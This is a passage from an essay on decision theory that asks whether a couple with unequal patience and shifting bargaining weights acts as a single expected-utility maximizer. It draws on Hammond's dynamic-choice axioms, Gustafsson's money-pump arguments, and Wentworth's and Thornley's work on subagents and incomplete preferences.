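- Time invariance: the group ranks streams of future consumption in the same way at every date, counting from that date.
- Stationarity: at any one date, adding the same first period to the front of two streams doesn't change which is better.

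Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Unequal patience rules out stationarity for any group that takes more than one member into account, so the group has to give up either consistency or invariance. *The aggregation of preferences* contains a related result, that social preferences can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency already assumes invariance, and they acknowledge in a footnote that many economists define consistency by whether people overturn their plans.

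Choices become consistent again if the weights change with the calendar date. After a day, Constantine's weight should be 0.5 and Patience's 0.8. Taking 10 at once then scores 13, and waiting for 15 scores 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35. These are the same totals as when they made the plan, so they wait. Millner and Heal originally claimed that a weighted sum is consistent only with weights of this form. Ma (2023), in a correction with the same title as their paper, *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, gives an example showing that such weights are sufficient but not necessary without a further assumption.

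The distinction also affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory results. They asked people to choose consumption streams for others who had different discount factors. About three-quarters of the choosers were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the participants made one-off choices. For example, they chose between 105 now and 160 a period later, then between the same amounts with both delayed by one period. Different answers to the two questions violate stationarity. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to let the first period pass and then ask the same person again.

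Millner and Heal use an example to ask which property a group should keep. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at age 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who insists on time invariance gives Ada some of Bertha's savings, because the sisters have equal claims but unequal wealth. A planner whose weights depend on the calendar date lets Bertha keep her money. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha.

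They find invariance more plausible as a description of how successive generations would use up a national oil reserve, because each generation decides for itself and those who made the earlier plan are no longer there to defend it. Ana and Ben are like the twins because the same two people are present throughout. If they restored equal weights every year, their choices would be dynamically inconsistent, and no single function over plans would describe what they do. Ben also could not trade part of his year 10 share for more consumption in year 0, because Ana would not accept a larger share that the couple was going to take back.

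## Which senses of coherence the composite satisfies

Different beliefs and unequal patience moved Ana's and Ben's weights, but one function still ranked all their plans, and with a court they kept to the best one. Without a court, whether the couple counts as a single expected-utility maximizer depends on what we mean by that. The phrase can stand for at least four claims:

- Unanimity: no plan open to the couple is better for both partners than the one it follows.
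- A fixed goal at the start: one utility function over outcomes explains which plan the couple chose in year 0.
- A fixed goal throughout: the couple ranks the futures open to it in the same way at every date, whatever has happened so far.
- A goal about histories: some utility function over complete histories is at its highest under what the couple does.

The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* uses the demanding sense of coherence. Its "VNM-agent", named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, maximizes one fixed utility function forever. Ana and Ben, with their uneven incomes and a discount factor of 0.72, do not meet that standard but do meet some of the others.

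### Plans that would be better for both

In year 0, no plan that both partners would stick to is better for both than the one they follow. An even split for life would be better for both if a court enforced it.

The same is true in year 2, when Ana expects 0.159 and Ben expects −0.241. If she consumed 1.05 and he consumed 0.95 every year from then on, she would expect 0.174 and he would expect −0.183. Both would gain because their consumption would no longer vary. But Ben would abandon this arrangement in his first rich year, when he could expect 0.159 by leaving.

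So the couple passes the test of unanimity only if we don't count the steady 1.05 and 0.95 as available. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, excludes it by counting a plan as available only if the agent can follow it intentionally. That requires that the agent would stick to the plan at every later choice it might face, and Ben wouldn't.

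The definition is for individuals, though, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doesn't accept an option's being unavailable as an excuse. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can't get A because they can't make their later self turn down C. Gustafsson replies that the preferences are still at fault, since the cycle is why the later self won't turn down C. One could say the same of the couple, which can't have an even split because of how it is made up.

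A footnote in the same book suggests why the reply is weaker against a couple. The philosopher Brian Hedden had compared an exploited individual to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally but reach a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson answers that the players reach that result only because they want different things. An individual whose preferences stay the same has no such conflict between earlier and later selves, and ought to be able to coordinate. Ana and Ben do want different things, so each can be rational while the couple wastes part of what it could have had. This defence of their rationality treats them as two agents.

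### An option that nobody uses

The equal-weight sum explains the couple's choice in year 0 only if the participation constraints limit the menu. If every division of the income is on the menu, no fixed pair of positive weights explains the choice, because maximizing a sum with such weights would give a constant split.

If a court takes away the right to leave, the split in Ana's first rich year changes from 1.151 and 0.849 to 1 and 1, even though nobody ever leaves under the couple's plan. This looks like choosing tea when tea, coffee and cocoa are available, but switching to coffee when there is no cocoa. Nobody with a single ranking of the three drinks, and no ties, would switch.

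Whether the couple does the same thing depends on how we list its options.

| What we count as an option | Chosen when either can leave | Chosen when a court prevents it | Does one ranking fit both choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A split in Ana's first rich year, or separation | 1.151 / 0.849, from a list that also has 1 / 1 and separation | 1 / 1, from the same list without separation | No |
| A lifetime plan that both partners would carry out | The plan with shifting shares, from a list without the even split | The even split, from a longer list | Yes |

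*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) gives the standard requirement that a single complete and transitive relation pick out the best options from every menu. The couple meets this requirement when the options are lifetime plans, because it ranks the even split above the shifting plan and chooses the shifting plan only when the even split is unavailable. On this description, the court adds options to the menu, and the couple chooses one of them.

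The list of splits is misleading because the couple can't choose 1 and 1 in that year while Ana is free to leave. If they split evenly that year, she could expect at most about 0.103, even with the largest later shares Ben would tolerate. Leaving is worth 0.159 to her, so she would leave.

If the couple has to take Ana's readiness to leave as given, the menu effect is just a change in the available options. If leaving is one of the couple's own acts, the even split was available all along, and the couple turned it down because of an option it didn't want. The man in the café can't explain his choice by a change in what was available, because he can still drink coffee when there is cocoa.

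One choice in year 0 is weak evidence for a fixed goal, since some weighted sum fits any single efficient choice. The claim has more content if the same weights also predict what the couple would choose from other menus. Equal weights predict an even split if there is a court or if both partners are patient enough, and they predict the shifting plan if there is no court and the discount factor is 0.72. These count as predictions provided that the starting weights don't depend on what each partner could get alone.

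The weights that the couple has reached by year 2 do worse on this test. Suppose a court unexpectedly becomes available that year, but they can use it only if both agree. Weights of 1.355 to 1 would give Ana 1.151 and Ben 0.849 for life. Ben would refuse, because that is worth about −0.58 to him and the existing plan is worth −0.241. Equal weights would select an even split, which Ana would refuse because it is worth 0 to her and she already expects 0.159. The constant splits that both would accept give Ana between 1.046 and 1.065, which correspond to weights between 1.10 and 1.14 to 1. The 1.355 was a rate of exchange at one point on one frontier, so we can't treat it as a preference that the couple would apply to a different set of options.

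### Equal menus, different choices

In years 0, 2 and 4 the couple has equal incomes and the same set of futures to choose from, and it chooses three different ones. One might try to save the fixed goal by saying that the couple finds all three equally good and lets the past break the tie. That doesn't work:

1. Suppose the couple finds the future it chooses in year 2, worth 0.159 to Ana and −0.241 to Ben, exactly as good as the one it chooses in year 4, worth −0.241 to Ana and 0.159 to Ben.
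2. By independence, a fair coin toss between the two is as good as either.
3. The coin toss is worth −0.041 to each partner. Starting again with an even split is worth −0.026 to each, so both prefer it to the coin toss.
4. By ex ante Pareto, the couple then prefers starting again to the coin toss, and therefore to both of the futures it actually chose.

So if the couple respects unanimity and satisfies independence, no single ranking of futures can explain its choices in both years. It violates separability if it keeps to the plan, and dynamic consistency if it keeps its original ranking.

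The couple's choices depend on events that didn't happen as well as on the past. Suppose each future year brought a small chance of a windfall that only a couple still together could collect. In year 1 Ana would have more to look forward to, so she would stay for less than 1.151, and her share in year 2 would be lower even if no windfall came. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* describes a similar effect in economies. People who care about an event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't occur. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy pursues when the event doesn't occur, which violates independence.

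### A utility function over complete histories

A complete history lists every year's incomes and every year's split. Consider a utility function that assigns 1 to each history the couple's plan can produce and 0 to every other history. Under this function, the plan has an expected utility of 1, and any departure from the plan has a lower one. The function never changes, and what the couple does in year 2 maximizes its expected value.

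But the same construction works for nearly any behavior. A couple that burned half its income whenever Ben's birthday fell on a Tuesday would also maximize such a function. As Gustafsson notes, if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, the requirements of rationality are compatible with any sequence of choices.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, similarly concedes that the doctrine that only consequences matter is a tautology until someone says what counts as a consequence, and he would rather people argued about that. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. How we describe outcomes then depends on which preferences we consider rational, so to apply this proposal to a composite, we would need to know what it can rationally care about.

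Harsanyi's premises already rule out the function above. Under Pareto indifference, the couple may prefer one history to another only if Ana or Ben has a preference between them. Take two histories in which they consume exactly the same amounts every year, but Ana is rich in year 1 in one and Ben is rich in the other. Both partners are indifferent between these histories because their utility depends only on consumption. The function gives one history 1 and the other 0, so it violates Pareto indifference. If we keep the expected-utility axioms, the only functions that satisfy Pareto indifference are fixed weighted sums, and as we saw, no fixed weights fit both year 2 and year 4.

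A simpler option is a yearly sum of the partners' utilities, with a weight of 1.355 on whoever was rich last and 1 on the other. Its predictions are definite, and they are correct for every year in the example once each partner has been rich. But it also predicts that a couple who could enforce an agreement in court would keep switching between 1.151 and 0.849, when in fact both would agree to an even split. We would have treated a constraint, the couple's inability to bind themselves, as one of their tastes. If Ana minded a broken promise for its own sake, that would be a taste, but it would belong in her utility function and we would have to redo the calculation.

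### Hammond's case for looking only forward

That leaves the fixed goal throughout, and the question of why any agent should have one. The best-known argument comes from Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He starts from how an agent behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events, and derives the ranking from the behaviour. As he restates it in 1992, the argument has three premises:

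- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a way of behaving in every finite decision tree.
- Consistency in subtrees: what the agent does at a point in a tree is what it would do if the tree had started there.
- Consequentialism: if two trees allow the same lotteries over consequences, the agent's behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

Ana's holiday shows how independence follows. Say there is a one-in-four chance that a rail strike keeps her at home. In one tree she books the mountains or the city before she knows about the strike. In the other she waits, and books only if there is no strike. In both trees she chooses between the same two lotteries, a 75% chance of the mountains or a 75% chance of the city, with home otherwise. Consequentialism requires her to choose the same lottery in both. Consistency requires her, when she books in the second tree, to choose as if there had never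 been a risk of a strike. So if she prefers a certain trip to the mountains over a certain trip to the city, she must also prefer the mountains when a strike is possible.

The three premises also imply that the ranking is complete and transitive. A further premise, that behaviour doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly, gives full expected-utility maximization.

Ana and Ben violate consistency in subtrees. They would split evenly in year 2 if their tree started there, but they split 1.151 to 0.849 when it is the third year of a longer tree. Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached year 2 faces only what is left of the tree. If an old resolution still matters, he says, it should go into the description of the consequences. For Ana and Ben, that would again mean including histories that neither of them cares about.

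A better defence is that the couple isn't facing a decision tree in Hammond's sense. In his trees, the agent can include in an earlier plan anything it can do later. He relies on this when he constructs the set of feasible lotteries by working backwards from the end. With participation constraints, this assumption can fail. Ana can consume 1.151 in year 1, and the couple can start again in year 2 if incomes are equal, but, as we saw, no self-enforcing plan combines the two.

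The same gap explains how the couple can have a fixed goal at the start but not throughout. Sarin and Wakker (1998) describe the usual link between the two, that an expected-utility maximizer does what it planned. This holds when the later menu contains only continuations that were available earlier. But Ana's year-1 constraint has ended by year 2, so the couple's menu then includes continuations that weren't available before.

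If we defend the couple by saying that the participation constraints limit its menu, we can't use Hammond's theorem to show that the couple is incoherent, but we also can't use it to show that the couple must maximize expected utility. If we instead put every division of the income on the menu and treat leaving as one of the couple's own moves, we get a proper decision tree. An agent with equal weights would then split the income evenly for life, but the couple doesn't.

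Hammond's restriction to finite trees also matters more for two people than for one. A finite tree has a last year, in which whoever is rich keeps everything. Nobody then has a reason to give in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Without a court, Ana and Ben would share nothing in any tree Hammond considers.

Hammond applies his axioms to groups and, with further premises about individual welfare, derives a sum of utilities like Harsanyi's. But his society follows a norm that prescribes an acceptable decision at every point in the decision tree. A planner or a court would need such a norm, whereas in the couple Ana decides for herself whether to stay.

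### Risks already borne and plans already made

Economists and philosophers who reject independence have mostly attacked consequentialism, the demand that choices look only forward. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, note that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply expected utility, so anyone who wants to keep to their plans without maximizing expected utility has to reject consequentialism. Machina (1989) does so in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. As Gul and Lantto report his view, an agent who has borne a risk that didn't come about has in a sense consumed it, and that risk may affect later preferences just as last night's dinner does.

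His best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children, called Abigail and Benjamin in Gustafsson's version. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child without one. She decides that Abigail will get it if the coin lands heads, and it does. If she looked only forward, she would want to toss again, but she gives the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson agrees that she should. On his account, she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favouritism.

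The couple resembles the mother in that an earlier chance event decides who gets more now. But the couple lacks her reason, since neither partner thinks it fair or otherwise good for Ana to get more because she was rich. Machina's view doesn't justify the payment in year 2 either. It lets past risks matter if the original ranking violates independence. Ana and Ben's original ranking is the equal-weight sum, in which risks already borne cancel out, so Machina's update leaves the weights at 1 to 1 and the couple would start again.

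Weaker versions of the forward-looking requirement don't help the couple. Gul and Lantto defend three conditions on behaviour in decision trees, each equivalent to a property called betweenness, which is weaker than independence. Under betweenness, a gamble between two lotteries ranks somewhere between them, so if they are equally good, the gamble is just as good. The argument about years 2 and 4 used independence only for that step. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, found that even under Machina's definition, smooth preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an unlikely event. The couple's choices at each date already fit a weighted sum, but the weights change between dates.

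*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends violations of separability in another way. If an agent values some uncertain prospects in their own right, and not merely for their possible outcomes, choices that seem self-defeating may not be irrational. This defense might excuse a person who hates risk in a way that no utility function over outcomes captures. It doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because they are expected-utility maximizers.

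McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, comes closer to describing what the couple does. He observes that applying Hammond's consequentialism to the first choice in a tree makes the tree's structure irrelevant, so choosing step by step must give the same result as settling everything at once. Ana and Ben would split evenly if they settled everything at once, but their shares would shift if they chose step by step. McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which an agent follows a plan it has adopted even where it would have acted differently without the plan. A resolute couple would pay Ana in year 2 because it had decided to in year 0.

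### Whether the case against resolve applies to threats

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all as answers to the arguments for expected utility. Those arguments rely on separability, which some of the six would violate. Here are his objections beside what Ana and Ben do:

| Way of being resolute | Gustafsson's objection | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan although you prefer not to | It is irrational to choose against your overall preference | Ben prefers paying in year 2 to separation |
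| Change your preferences to suit the plan | If you have to give up the old preferences, they were at fault | Neither partner's tastes change, but the weights do |
| Become unable to depart from the plan | People can depart from plans, and tying yourself down would be a separate option | Ben can refuse to pay, but he can't start again without Ana |
| Have a second-order preference for steadfastness | Anything you care about belongs among your ordinary preferences | Neither has such a preference |
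| Count keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason in itself | Both care only about consumption |
| Keep to the plan unless you prefer to depart | Departing isn't irrational if you are indifferent | Ana is indifferent to leaving in year 1, but a share slightly above 1.151 would settle it |

Most of these objections don't apply to the partners as individuals. Ben pays in year 2 because he narrowly prefers it to living alone, not to honour a sunk cost or an old resolution. The past matters because it affects how Ana will respond. She would go on sharing if he kept his whole income in year 0, but would stop if he did so in year 2. Each partner looks only forward, but what they expect of each other depends on history. Game theorists generally apply the forward-looking requirement to individual players. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* distinguishes two versions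 of it, both about how a person evaluates their own acts.

The objection about changed preferences does count against treating the couple as a single agent. If the couple can carry out its plan only by changing its weights from 1:1 to 1.355:1, then it could not have carried out the plan with the original weights. Ana's threat explains why Ben pays, but it doesn't give the couple a fixed ranking that puts paying first. Saying that the couple resolved to pay describes two people who would each lose by refusing.

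Requiring separability of the couple as a whole would end all sharing between Ana and Ben, which is a reason not to require it. What the partners did in any year could then depend only on their incomes that year and on what could still happen. If one of them refused to share, they would still share the next year as if nothing had occurred. Whoever was rich could therefore keep everything without later consequences, so nobody would ever give. Even the couple that starts afresh in every equal-income year has to remember whether someone has refused. An individual with stable preferences, by contrast, loses nothing by ignoring the past.

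## Whether a trader can exploit the composite

The couple ranks the same futures one way in year 0 and another way in year 2. A common test of whether such a pattern harms an agent is whether an outsider could make money from it.

### How a money pump works

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes she has her original offer back and has lost $60.

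The dean's scheme works because her preferences run in a circle and she considers each trade as if it were the last. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows how looking ahead protects her. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that once she reaches the associate post, she will pay to go back to the full professorship. The second trade would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus $20, which she likes less than the assistant post. So she makes the first trade and stops.

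A dean who expects this can change the order. He first offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. So she must now either pay $20 to keep the full professorship or end up with the associate post. She pays, although she could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this the Upfront Money Pump. If a cent is never enough to change her mind between neighbouring options, the dean can take a million dollars from her with a longer list of offers.

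These arguments rest on three conditions. The agent must know every offer in advance, because losing to someone better informed doesn't show that she is irrational. She must choose at each point by what she can still get, which is the separability condition described earlier. And her preferences must stay the same throughout. Someone who sells a piano, later falls in love with music and buys it back at a loss doesn't have circular preferences, because her tastes changed between the two trades.

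In any one year, Ana and Ben's weighted sum ranks all options in a single order, so the dean has no cycle of preferences to exploit. A trader can exploit the couple only after the weights change.

### A ticket that changes hands twice

Suppose the town holds a festival in some years. Ana caters for it, so she is rich in exactly those years. Each household gets one ticket to the closing concert, in one person's name, and loses it if the household breaks up. The concert is worth 1.0 to Ana and 1.1 to Ben, in hundredths of the utility units used so far, so the ticket hardly affects the rest of their plan. The ticket starts in Ana's name. Only the trader can change the name, and each change lowers each partner's utility by 0.01 in the same small units.

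The couple decides on each offer as it comes, using its current weights (scaled to add up to 1), and does not change how income is divided.

| | Weights (Ana / Ben) | Value if Ana goes | Value if Ben goes | What the couple does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, equal incomes | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Pays to put Ben's name on the ticket |
| Year 1, Ana is rich | 0.575 / 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.4675 | Pays to put Ana's name back |

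Ana goes to the concert, as she would have done anyway, and each partner has lost 0.02. The trader could have charged each of them as much as 0.05 for the first change and 0.1075 for the second, which together come to about a sixth of what the ticket is worth to Ana.

If every festival's ticket starts in Ana's name, the trader can repeat the scheme in a year when Ben is rich, this time with weights of 0.425 and 0.575. The couple will then pay up to 0.2075 each to give Ben the ticket and, at the next festival, up to 0.1075 each to return it to Ana. On average, the person who was rich most recently changes from Ana to Ben and back to Ana once every six years.

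The trade works only with an item whose value to Ben, divided by its value to Ana, lies between 0.738 and 1.355, the two ratios between which the couple's weights move. If the discount factor is above about 0.81, the weights settle and the trade stops working. A trader also couldn't take a million dollars from the couple this way, because one partner would leave long before that.

So far the couple has lost only because it didn't know about the second offer. Suppose it knows about both offers and knows that it will judge the second by its festival-year weights. Then it can see in year 0 that Ana will end up with the ticket whatever it does, so it turns down the first change. Foresight defeated the dean's first scheme in the same way, so the trader needs an upfront version of the trade.

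### Deciding by contract or by consent

The partners could instead agree in year 0 on how to respond to every offer, as part of the same plan that divides their income. The best such plan never loses money to a pump. If it included two payments that left the ticket where it started, removing them would make both partners better off and neither more inclined to leave, so the plan could not have been the best one.

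The plan they would choose is a little surprising, because Ben would rather Ana went to the concert. She loses the ticket if she leaves, so having it in her name helps keep her from leaving in her rich year. She will then stay for a consumption of about 1.142, instead of 1.151, until one of them is next rich. That difference is worth about 1.34 to Ben, and the concert is worth only 1.1 to him.

So under the contract they turn down the trader's first offer, and the trader has no second offer to make. Their mistake in year 0 was to use the weights from a year when nobody was rich to value a concert that will take place when Ana is rich. A couple that plans ahead values each benefit at the weights of the event in which somebody enjoys it. Its weights still shift just as much, but it never reverses its decision about the ticket.

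Alternatively, the couple could accept an offer only if both partners gain from that trade by itself. Ana would refuse to give up the ticket in year 0, so the trading would stop there. This rule is safe even against offers nobody foresaw. Each trade the couple accepts leaves neither partner worse off, so no series of trades can return them to where they began with less money.

| Way of deciding | Year 0 | Festival year | Result |
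|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights, offer by offer | Pays | Pays again | Ana goes, and each partner is down 0.02 |
| Contract covering the offers | Refuses | Nothing to change | Ana goes, and Ben gains about 1.34 from the lower share she accepts |
| Consent of both to each trade | Ana refuses | Nothing to change | Ana goes, and nobody pays or gains |

But requiring consent can block changes that would together benefit both partners. Suppose a second ticket, to another concert, is in Ben's name and is worth 1.0 to him and 1.1 to Ana. Changing the names on both tickets would make each partner better off by 0.1, less 0.02 in fees. If the changes are offered one at a time, each partner vetoes the change to the ticket in their own name.

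### Committees and the contracts they would sign

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) defends modeling agents that nobody can exploit as groups of subagents who must all consent to any change. His example is a committee of two that chooses pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. It has no preference between the two and no utility function over toppings, yet a trader can't take money from it. Wentworth argues that such committees can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options.

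He uses this to explain choices that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, the conflict disappears, because the person can't get from one to the other. Similarly, "equal incomes, Ana was rich last" and "equal incomes, Ben was rich last" are different states of the couple, and the partners would never both vote to move from one to the other. But unlike the pizza committee, the couple changes state when one partner could do better by leaving.

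A committee that no one can exploit may still do badly. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that a system has a utility function only if it is immune to money pumps and also doesn't pass up free money. Ana and Ben pass it up when they veto the two changes of name.

Wentworth later changed his mind for this reason. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that subagents who veto each other's trades would gain by signing a contract that fills in the missing preferences. Their example uses these utilities:

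| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that John will allow the first trade and David the second. One of these offers may be much more common than the other, so they draw lots beforehand to decide whether each must give up his veto, with odds that leave the probability of anchovy unchanged. The contract then only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so both expect to gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group which has used up all such gains acts like a single utility maximizer.

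They assume that the members can sign any contract and that the bargaining doesn't break down. Without enforcement, the agreement fails in a single evening. Once John allows the anchovy, David has his favourite of the three pizzas and would only lose by giving it up for pepperoni. John foresees this, so he vetoes the anchovy and they keep the mushroom pizza.

Ana and Ben can do better because they will still be dealing with each other next year. Suppose they have equal incomes and equal weights. Ana gives Ben the first ticket for a concert this year, and he promises to let her have the second when the offer comes next year. He will lose 1.0 and a small fee by keeping the promise. If next year's incomes are equal again, he would lose about 22 by breaking up, so he keeps his word.

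If Ben is rich next year, though, he will already be indifferent between staying and leaving, so he would give up the ticket and stay only if he got something else worth 1.0 to him. Ana would lose about 1.35 by providing it, and the ticket is worth only 1.1 to her, so their best plan releases him from the promise in that case. Ana therefore has a two-in-three chance of getting the second ticket. Even before discounting, its expected value to her is about 0.73, less than the 1.0 she gives up now, so she vetoes the first change unless Ben adds something.

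He could add money, but then they would hardly need the promise. The agreement matters more for subagents that cannot pay each other, as may be true of the drives within one person.

Whether Ben keeps the promise again depends on patience. With a discount factor of 0.85 and an even split, he would lose about 14 by breaking up even in his rich years, so he would keep the promise in every event. Wentworth and Lorell's argument then works without a court to enforce the promise. At 0.72, it works only in the events where Ben would lose something by breaking up. Subagents that cannot bind themselves have a reason to fill in some of their missing preferences, but nothing here leads them to form a single utility function.

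### Whether missing preferences lead to losses at all

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects to a different step in the argument, pointing out that the standard theorems derive expected utility from axioms without mentioning exploitation. Money-pump arguments try to support the axioms, but they need further assumptions that may be false. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the case for those axioms depends heavily on whether a trader can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

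A gap differs from indifference in that a small bonus may not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Under the consent rule, the couple has a gap about the ticket. If the trader offered each partner 0.01 to change the name to Ben's, instead of charging for it, Ana would still refuse.

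Suppose an agent with such a gap trades the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has lost a dollar, but its preferences didn't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that knows what offers are coming and thinks ahead can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference.

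In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley makes the corresponding reply about pizza. Wentworth and Lorell's committee misses the pepperoni because its members veto each trade without looking ahead. An agent that foresaw both offers could accept the anchovy and then trade it for the pepperoni, without a contract and without filling its preference gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar rule and distinguishes two things one might want from it: that nobody can force the agent into a sure loss, and that the agent never passes up a sure gain. A commenter on that paper replied that such a rule may only make the agent fill in its preferences all at the first step instead of over time.

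That dispute is about a single agent deciding what to do next. Thornley's policy has another gap when it is applied to a committee whose members can each block a trade. Once the committee has the anchovy, the policy allows it to keep it, since anchovy isn't worse than the mushroom they turned down. David would then block the second trade, leaving John with his least favourite. John can foresee this, so he will let the anchovy through only if something binds David to the second trade.

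### Weighing everyone's prospects afresh

In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) also shows how a rule that looks reasonable at every step can leave everyone worse off. The rule, ex-ante prioritarianism, treats helping people as more important the worse their prospects are. It takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises ever more slowly, and adds up the results.

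Let the function be the square root. A fair coin lands, and the rule then has to choose:

- After heads, either Alice and Bob get 1 each, or Alice gets 1.45 and Bob 0.6.
- After tails, either they get 1 each, or Alice gets 0.6 and Bob 1.45.

The square roots of 1.45 and 0.6 add up to about 1.98, and the square roots of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the rule picks the equal outcome whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, Alice and Bob would both prefer the plan of picking the unequal outcome either way, because it gives each of them an expected 1.025 instead of 1. Gustafsson proves the same result for every function of this shape.

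Gustafsson's rule fails because it weighs people's prospects again after the coin has landed, favouring whoever has done badly. The couple that decides by its current weights also does this, except that it favours whoever has done well. The same failure arises with a ticket that goes to the poorer partner by default. Suppose Ana and Ben know that one of them will be rich this year, with equal chances. The ticket will carry the other partner's name unless they change it. Once they know who is rich, the trader will offer to change the name for 0.01 each.

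If Ana is rich, the couple's weights favour giving her the ticket, by 0.575 to 0.4675. If Ben is rich, they favour giving it to him, by 0.6325 to 0.425. The couple pays in both cases. But each partner has an even chance of going to the concert with or without the change, so the only effect is that each loses 0.01. Both would have voted against the change beforehand.

This example also meets the conditions for a recent money pump. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) discuss people who prefer bets with known odds, such as a coin toss, to bets with unknown odds. They show that such a person must sometimes prefer X to Y while knowing that she will prefer Y once she learns whether some event has happened, whatever the answer. They then show how a trader can exploit anyone in that position. She holds X, and the trader offers to let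 her keep it for good if she pays a little now. If she refuses, she will learn whether the event has happened and the trader will offer her Y. She can see that she would accept Y, so she pays to keep X.

Earlier money pumps of this kind relied on a strong form of backward induction, in which the agent expects to choose rationally even after she has made an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that she expects to choose rationally at points she can reach without making an irrational choice. Their pump still requires her to look ahead, but they also give a variant for agents who don't.

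The first half of their argument doesn't apply to the couple because it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes never change, and the couple ranks "Ana goes to the concert" and "Ben goes to the concert" differently at different dates. The second half requires only the expected reversal, which the couple has. Both partners prefer the default before the incomes are known, but afterwards the couple pays to overturn it in either case. So the trader can charge each partner 0.005 in advance to make the default permanent, although they could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

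This upfront pump works on a couple that foresees every offer and applies its current weights to each. It doesn't work on a couple that decides by consent, because the poorer partner vetoes the change of name, so nobody needs protection from it.

A couple with a contract is also safe, though an observer might not think so. Under the contract, they turn down the advance offer and then pay 0.01 each to give the ticket to the richer partner. In return, the richer partner accepts a smaller share of the income, which leaves the other partner ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 even after losing the ticket and paying the fee. A couple that decides offer by offer pays the same fee to transfer the ticket but doesn't reduce the richer partner's share. It ignores the fact that the richer partner's high weight was meant to keep that partner from leaving, which the ticket now partly does.

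### Paying someone to enforce promises

Suppose an outsider offers to enforce an even split of the couple's income from year 0 on, as a court would, and charges each partner 0.005 a year. Each partner then consumes 0.995 every year, for an expected lifetime utility of −0.018. Without the outsider, their best plan gives each of them −0.026, so both accept.

They would pay up to about 0.7% of their income every year for this. If the outsider first arrived in year 2, they could pay more. The range of steady splits that both would accept is then about 0.02 wide, so the fee and any gain they keep can together total 1% of their joint income.

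Paying the court resembles the upfront pump, since in both cases the couple pays an outsider to take away a choice it would otherwise make later. The difference is what the partners could get without the outsider. If they refused the trader's ticket, they could still keep the default for free, because either partner could secure it with a veto. Without the court, they couldn't have an even split, because whoever is rich would leave.

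If we treat the couple as one agent, Gustafsson's reply about circular preferences applies again, because the couple's own preferences prevent it from reaching the even split. But both partners do better by paying the fee than they could without it, whether alone or together, so neither is exploited.

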